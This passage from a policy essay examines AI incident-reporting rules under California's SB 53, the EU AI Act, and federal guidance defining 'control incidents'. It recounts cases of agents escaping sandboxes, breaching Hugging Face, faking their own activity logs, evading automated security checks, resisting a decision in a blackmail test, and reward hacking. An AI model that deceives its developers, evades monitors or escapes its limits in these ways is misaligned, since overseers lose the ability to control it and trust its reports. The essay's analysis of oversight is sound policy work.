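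On August 10 two committees of the California State Assembly held a joint hearing. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report all their security breaches. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

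Arnold and Llerena had already examined the breach under the fourth category in July. Nobody had died or suffered an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the other three did not apply. They considered each part of the fourth:

- *Deception.* The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But they might simply have used every available means, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
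- *The exclusion for evaluations.* OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to make agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. The exclusion therefore probably did not apply.
- *Catastrophic risk.* This was the hardest part to satisfy, because a breach with limited costs and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler explanation, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's exclusion is worded more narrowly than that. If it covered every event during an evaluation, a company could avoid reporting a model's deception just because it happened during an unrelated maths test.

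The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing. An investigation published in late August by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The Next Web adds that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid humans. The state's conclusion was reasonable on August 10 but is harder to defend on the later evidence. Whether there was a catastrophic risk remains an open question. Agents had carried out a cyberattack without human direction and escaped their developer's control. The law lists both as routes to catastrophe, but neither came close to the scale it requires.

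OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports doubts about the company's motives. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the breach.

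California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other powers. His office opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for more information, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 the state sued under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

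The lawsuit also gives a rare count of failures in testing. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The 80 cases may range from a brief escape onto the internet to something much worse. If the figure is roughly right, most of them never became public, and California learned of them only through an investigation that followed a major breach.

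### The EU's response

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their models' break-ins before announcing them, according to Commission officials cited in Foo's July 31 article, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials said that the companies would send more information and that the Commission might follow up formally, but they did not say whether either company had filed a report under Article 55.

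Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach under the EU AI Act. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of Article 2(8). OpenAI says the main model involved was an internal research model that it never placed on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that another model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

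The best argument that Article 55 required a report is that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. The exclusion covers testing before a model reaches the market, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. Its agents also contributed to the harm by copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The harm would still have to be serious, and it is not obvious that it was. If OpenAI had run the same test with only its internal model, Hugging Face could have suffered almost the same attack, but there would have been much less reason to think that Article 55 applied.

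OpenAI's other filings do not clarify the threshold. In the spring, its agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages, and in September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the takeover. Hennis doubts that it was a serious incident, because it caused no deaths, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did little apparent damage to property. The Code of Practice makes such a filing easier by stating that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing".

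The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so there is no way to judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". In another case, "RubyGems", the Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

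The Commission has since begun to use its new enforcement powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, said that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

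A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can face a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can also run its own evaluation of a model if the information is not enough, and can demand access to the model and its source code. The office could learn far more by using these powers than from a short incident report, but it first has to know that something has happened.

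### The case for narrow duties

A narrow reporting duty is easier to follow. Testing produces an enormous number of small failures, and a state emergency office doesn't need a report on each one. The staff who would write the reports may also be the people trying to stop the problem they are reporting.

Companies also need to know when they are breaking the law, especially since SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A death is easy to recognise, but "unexpected behaviour" could describe much of what happens in a training run. This is a good argument for California's three categories that require harm. It does not support the fourth, which is narrow but still unclear, because a developer has to decide what counts as deception and how much the risk of catastrophe has grown.

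Confidentiality is a weaker reason. A report about an escape could reveal a security flaw or a trade secret, but the state can control who reads it, as SB 53 already does. Under the law, as copied by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services must leave out of its own reports anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, according to the California Legislature.

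Arnold and Llerena's stronger objection to the present rules is that a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event points to greater catastrophic risk, until it has investigated. The law therefore requires a report only when somebody already has the information that the report should help to produce. Even without a reporting law, the government would learn of an event that killed dozens of people.

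The reports require little more than a date and a brief description, so Arnold and Llerena think many more events could qualify without much extra work. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety or security. Companies could report most of these periodically in anonymised groups and send urgent notices only for the worst. They would then have less reason to avoid difficult tests for fear of what they might have to disclose.

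Arnold and Llerena's proposal would cover the mining agent and probably the coding cheat. It would also be somewhat vaguer than narrow duties, since a developer could say it had expected its model to cheat. They would let an agency refine the categories over time and remove kinds of event that have become well understood.

SB 53 already provides for a yearly review of its definitions. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal incident-reporting rules or guidance that are at least as strict as the state's, so California could eventually accept reports made under a federal definition instead of its own.

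## Definitions based on loss of control instead of harm

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives a different kind of federal definition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the document on October 16, 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents.

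The central term is *control incident* (in full, "SI control incident"), which means that an agent breaks the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone is harmed. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the agencies apply the term to existing agents.

Earlier federal plans focused on harm. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a NIST workshop in May, quote the government's AI Action Plan, whose goal was to limit the damage to critical services and infrastructure if AI systems failed. That summer, several companies' models broke out of their test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many of those companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened. If most of these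 escapes caused no harm, a harm-based definition would leave them out.

### What makes an event a control incident

An event is a control incident if one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures an operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight.

The agencies define an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions on its own in pursuit of a goal. An agent usually consists of a generative model and software that gives the model tools. A model that only writes text, like the one in the flipped-sign case, does not meet this definition.

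The agencies set no threshold for "significant". They list severity scores as an area for future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. Opening one forbidden file and emptying a bank account both go beyond an agent's task, but for now each developer decides how serious such an action must be to count as significant.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. Suppose an agent is summarising emails, and one contains a hidden command to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the attacker has instructed it, so the agencies would not treat its action as the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, defends the distinction by arguing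 that an attack and an agent's own decision to cross a boundary are very different events, even if they produce similar headlines.

What counts as an instruction is less clear in training, where developers steer a model largely through reward. A flawed scoring program that rewards cheating is not, in the ordinary sense, an instruction to cheat. One could argue that the developer has in effect asked for the cheating, but that argument would excuse most failures in reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever the score rewards.

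The limits can be explicit or implicit. Implicit limits matter for Anthropic's four cyber tests, because the company had not told its models where they could look for the secret. But a developer that invents a fictional company for its model to attack plainly does not want it to attack a real one. People had left the internet connection open, but that does not excuse the models' actions, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error.

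A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it "may or may not affect an external party". The definition does not exclude research and testing, which the EU excludes, or evaluations designed to elicit deception, which California excludes.

In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. That wording brings back something close to a harm test. An agent that broke out of its sandbox into a sealed research network might not count, because it would have affected nothing beyond the laboratory. The guidance itself, which is more carefully drafted than the press release, has no such condition.

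Definitions of incidents in computer security had already stopped requiring harm. Under NIST's existing definition, which also appears in federal law, a violation of security policies or an imminent threat of one counts as a cybersecurity incident. The agencies distinguish the two kinds of incident by the role of the system involved. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into a stranger's database causes both, but one that moves a robot arm or sends a payment without permission may cause only a control incident.

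### Near-misses of control

The agencies define a control near-miss as an event that did not result in a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. In such an event, the agent nearly escapes its limits but may not come close to hurting anyone.

Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and the internet. If the agent attacks the first and fails, the event is probably a near-miss. If it gets past the first but is stopped by the second, it has already compromised a control, so the event is a full control incident if it is significant. Aviation investigators would probably treat both events as ordinary incidents, and the AI Incident Database would normally leave both out.

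"Imminent" describes a close call, but "reasonably foreseeable" is much looser and resembles the OECD's "could plausibly lead to". The blackmail test is therefore as hard to classify here as under the OECD's definition. The agencies' wording requires the event itself to present the risk, and the test only provided evidence of a risk elsewhere. This favours leaving the test out, though a developer could reasonably decide otherwise.

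### How the cases come out

| Case | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign | No | The model only wrote text, and it followed the reward its developers had given it by mistake |
| Coding cheat | Doubtful | It sabotaged a tool for detecting cheating, but in a task that researchers had set up to see whether it would |
| Blackmail test | Probably not | The company whose decision it resisted was fictional |
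| Mining agent | Yes | It opened a channel from the training servers to an outside address, which no task required |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes, by May 26 at the latest | Agents reached the internet without permission |
| Anthropic's four cyber tests | Yes | Models attacked real systems instead of fictional ones |
| Police tip | Arguable | The model could use live websites, and Anthropic had not ruled out forms in general |
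| Visa applications | Yes, if significant | The model left a practice form for the real one |
| Epoch probe | Probably | Agents probed an outsider's website and impersonated its staff, though much depends on their instructions |
| Uber crash | No | The car was doing its assigned task and did it badly |

Defining incidents by loss of control instead of harm makes the most difference for the mining agent. The reason to record the case is now the remote-access channel the agent opened, not the processor time it used. An agent that opened the same channel but never mined anything would still qualify.

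Under a definition based on loss of control, the Hugging Face case becomes an incident much earlier. OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet by May 26, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. An agent had begun using a package server as a message board on May 12, and even that could count as the start of the incident, since many of the agents had no permitted way to contact one another.

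The two cases involving government websites look similar but are classified differently. Hoefer explains that the model behind the visa applications was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model crossed that boundary and submitted the real form, which it had found on a State Department website.

Anthropic had given the model behind the police tip a much vaguer assignment, to invent a task for whatever page it reached and then carry it out. One can argue either that Anthropic implicitly forbade false statements to the police or that the model stayed within its assignment and carried it out irresponsibly. The agencies list unauthorised communication with an outsider as an example of a control incident, but to apply that example, one must first decide what the operator had authorised.

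The agents in the Epoch probe obtained no private data, so the probe counts as near harm at most under the AI Incident Database's rules. Under the control definition, if probing the website went beyond the limits of the agents' test, the incident happened as soon as they started, whether or not Epoch AI's defences held.

The Uber crash, which caused the only death among the thirteen cases, is not a control incident because the car never exceeded the limits of its task. A government that collected only reports of control incidents would miss fatal accidents caused by incompetent systems, so it would also need harm-based reports.

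Definitions based on loss of control add only a few of the thirteen cases, but the thirteen include only published cases. Many of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI allegedly reported to California's attorney general would probably qualify too, even if they hurt nobody.

### Failures that break no limit

The control definition fits escapes better than it fits most training failures. The imaginary cleaning robot, for example, breaks vases and wastes bleach with movements its designer allowed, so it has not clearly compromised any control.

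Negative side effects can be serious and still fall outside the definition. Suppose a company gives an agent permission to delete files and asks it to free some disk space. The agent then deletes the only copy of an employee's results. It used its permission for the assigned task. The company could argue that it had an implicit policy against deleting valuable work, but it would have stated that policy only after the loss.

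Under the definition, whether reward hacking counts depends on the method. GPT-5-mini in the boat race and the OpenAI agent asked to recreate a software package both got a high score without doing the task. GPT-5-mini collected points by stepping on and off one square, which was a legal move in the game. The OpenAI agent exploited a flaw in the testing interface to copy the original package, so it much more plausibly compromised a control.

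An editor could include the boat by treating "do the task honestly" as an implicit policy. Every reward hack would then break a limit, and half the episodes in a badly affected training run might count as control incidents unless the word "significant" in the definition excluded them. The narrower reading, which leaves out this implicit policy, is more workable. Developers could track ordinary cheating separately by recording the share of attempts that involve it.

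That separate record would matter because cheating can lead to escapes. The break-in at Hugging Face was an attempt to score well on a test. An agent may learn over thousands of harmless episodes that exploiting loopholes is rewarded, but the control definition counts an incident only once one of those loopholes is in a security measure.

### What the guidance asks developers to do

Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance is especially relevant to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agents in the Hugging Face breach and in Anthropic's cyber tests had reduced safeguards, and most of their models were unreleased.

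The ten practices follow the course of an incident, from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting. Much of the advice on preparation addresses faults that those tests exposed. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and keep agents from communicating through unintended channels. They should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.

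Another recommendation is to give each agent instructions that clearly state its task and any restrictions. This makes the control definition easier to apply, since an investigator can compare the agent's actions with instructions written beforehand. A clear instruction about forms would have settled most of the argument over the police tip.

According to Hoefer, the agencies want developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, look for the root cause and write a report afterwards. Some of these requests address problems that have occurred recently. OpenAI wiped its agents' message board when it rebuilt a server in July, and METR's investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

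Developers should strengthen their controls before they restart the agents. Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to hear about the risks and then help decide whether to pause or resume a project. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI decided that an alert did not require them to stop an evaluation.

The last three practices are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance sets up channels for companies to report incidents and near-misses to the three agencies. The government could therefore learn of a contained failure in a training run directly from the company, without the failure first appearing in the news.

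But no company has to send anything. The NSA "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt the practices, which Johnson describes as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. Encouragement may be enough for companies that already want to disclose, but it gives companies that would rather not disclose no new reason to do so.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November 2, announces the agency's report on its May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. NIST's plans include revising its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying who is responsible for what when a system's developer, deployer and user are different organisations. In the Epoch probe, for example, an outside company was running the tests.

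### The White House's demand for disclosure

A week before the agencies published their guidance, the White House had made a stricter demand. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the demand on October 9. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) says that Anthropic's visa applications prompted the demand.

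Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, points out that the force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Aydogan also cites a State Department official who confirmed the number of visa applications and said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

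The force held its first formal meeting on October 15. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report such events to the government. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began with that meeting, they will end in mid-February 2027. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building its reporting system. Companies therefore faced a demand for immediate reports before the procedure for making them was settled.

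The demand and the guidance cover different events. Hoefer says the task force is interested in incidents involving advanced models generally, including jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. A jailbreak is not normally a control incident, because somebody directed the model to misbehave. The mining agent case clearly is a control incident, but whether the task force would expect a report about an agent that harmed only its developer is uncertain. Michael's process could remove the uncertainty if it used the agencies' definition for failures in training and testing and added a separate category for attacks by outsiders.

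A requirement to report "immediately" also leaves a gap if it applies only once a company discovers the failure. The false police tip went out on July 18, Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Such a rule would have shortened the delay by only days, and a company with poor monitoring could comply fully while learning about its failures months late.

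### GovAI's proposals for compulsory reports

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief points out that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators.

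How many contained failures this would cover depends on which outcome a near miss must come close to. If that outcome is harm to an outsider, the definition would probably include the mining agent but not an agent that escaped its sandbox into a sealed internal network. If lawmakers combined Kara's proposal with the agencies' definitions, companies would have to report both cases. Even the combined definitions would not cover the flipped sign or ordinary reward hacking.

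Kara also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, but the investigation was limited in scope and left important questions open. OpenAI notified authorities in the EU, but the rules there do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

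Kara also recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. When a developer fails to notice what its own agents are doing, the victim cannot always identify them. Hugging Face, for example, announced the attack on its servers without knowing which model was responsible. Kara would also require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and would have someone check that they fixed it.

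### Who judges and who reports

Deciding what counts as "significant" or "uninstructed" still takes judgement, but those judgements are easier to check than whether a contained failure "could plausibly" lead to harm. A reviewer can use logs to check whether an agent contacted an address outside its approved list. Judging plausible harm requires a prediction, and two honest experts may never agree on it. The agencies could reduce the remaining discretion by setting common thresholds, as California did when it gave exact figures for hard braking by self-driving test cars.

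A definition based on the operator's own limits can favour operators that set few of them. Suppose one laboratory forbids its agents to use the internet, while another leaves the connection open and writes no rule about it. If the same model scans a stranger's website from each laboratory, the first has a clear control incident and the second can argue that it has none. The more careful laboratory could then end up with the worse record. Including implicit limits in the definition helps, and so would a minimum set of rules for every test.

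Developers would also be reporting on themselves, using severity criteria they had written and logs that only they could see. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim may notice, and the agencies advise developers to give such outsiders a way to contact them. A contained failure has no outside victim, so if the developer's monitoring misses it or a manager decides that it was not significant, probably nobody outside the developer will find out.

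AI systems do much of that monitoring. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models in tests because there is so much data (reported by Johnson). The agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone.

They also recommend independent auditors. Some critics think that OpenAI and Anthropic already depend too much on a few small evaluators, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. Those firms know how to investigate a break-in, but fewer are likely to have much experience working out why a language model attacked someone, so a mixed team would make sense. A random sample of logs is enough for an auditor to test whether a developer is leaving out events that meet its own criteria.

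### Lawsuits and secrecy

A candid report can be used against the company that writes it. Hoefer observes that an account of what failed, what the engineers knew and when helps prevent the next incident, but would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI allegedly disclosed its 80 losses of control to California's attorney general during an investigation. The state then sued, and the figure became public. Another company's lawyers might conclude that engineers should write down as little as possible.

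Kara proposes pilot schemes for *safe harbours*, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. A sensible version would protect the report but not the conduct it describes. Hugging Face could still sue over the damage and use its own server logs as evidence, but it could not rely on OpenAI's confidential report. A company could lose the protection if it delayed its report or left out something important. Starting with pilots seems right, because a badly drafted safe harbour could let a reckless developer avoid the consequences of a serious failure by being the first to report it.

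A 2015 American law that protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats is a partial model for protecting developers who report control incidents. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that associations of infrastructure operators want Congress to renew it for ten more years. A developer reporting a control incident has more to lose than most companies that share threat information, because it is describing what its own system did rather than what an attacker did. It would therefore need protection written specifically for reporting control incidents.

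Confidential reports make candour easier but can stop other developers from learning anything. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes a formal report to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and the public. A company can file a formal report without taking part in that exchange. Anthropic searched its records in July because OpenAI had publicly announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had told only the NSA, Anthropic might not have known to look for its own four break-ins.

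Some details need to stay secret, at least until someone has fixed the flaw an agent used. Partly for this reason, Anthropic withheld the names of the government agencies whose websites its models had misused, but it still described what the models did. Other developers would benefit most from knowing the task, the limit the agent broke, how it did so and what stopped it. A government office could publish those four facts without naming the company, much as NASA removes names from pilots' safety reports. Anonymity would be harder than in aviation, though, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced agents, and someone might recognize one of them from an unusual test.
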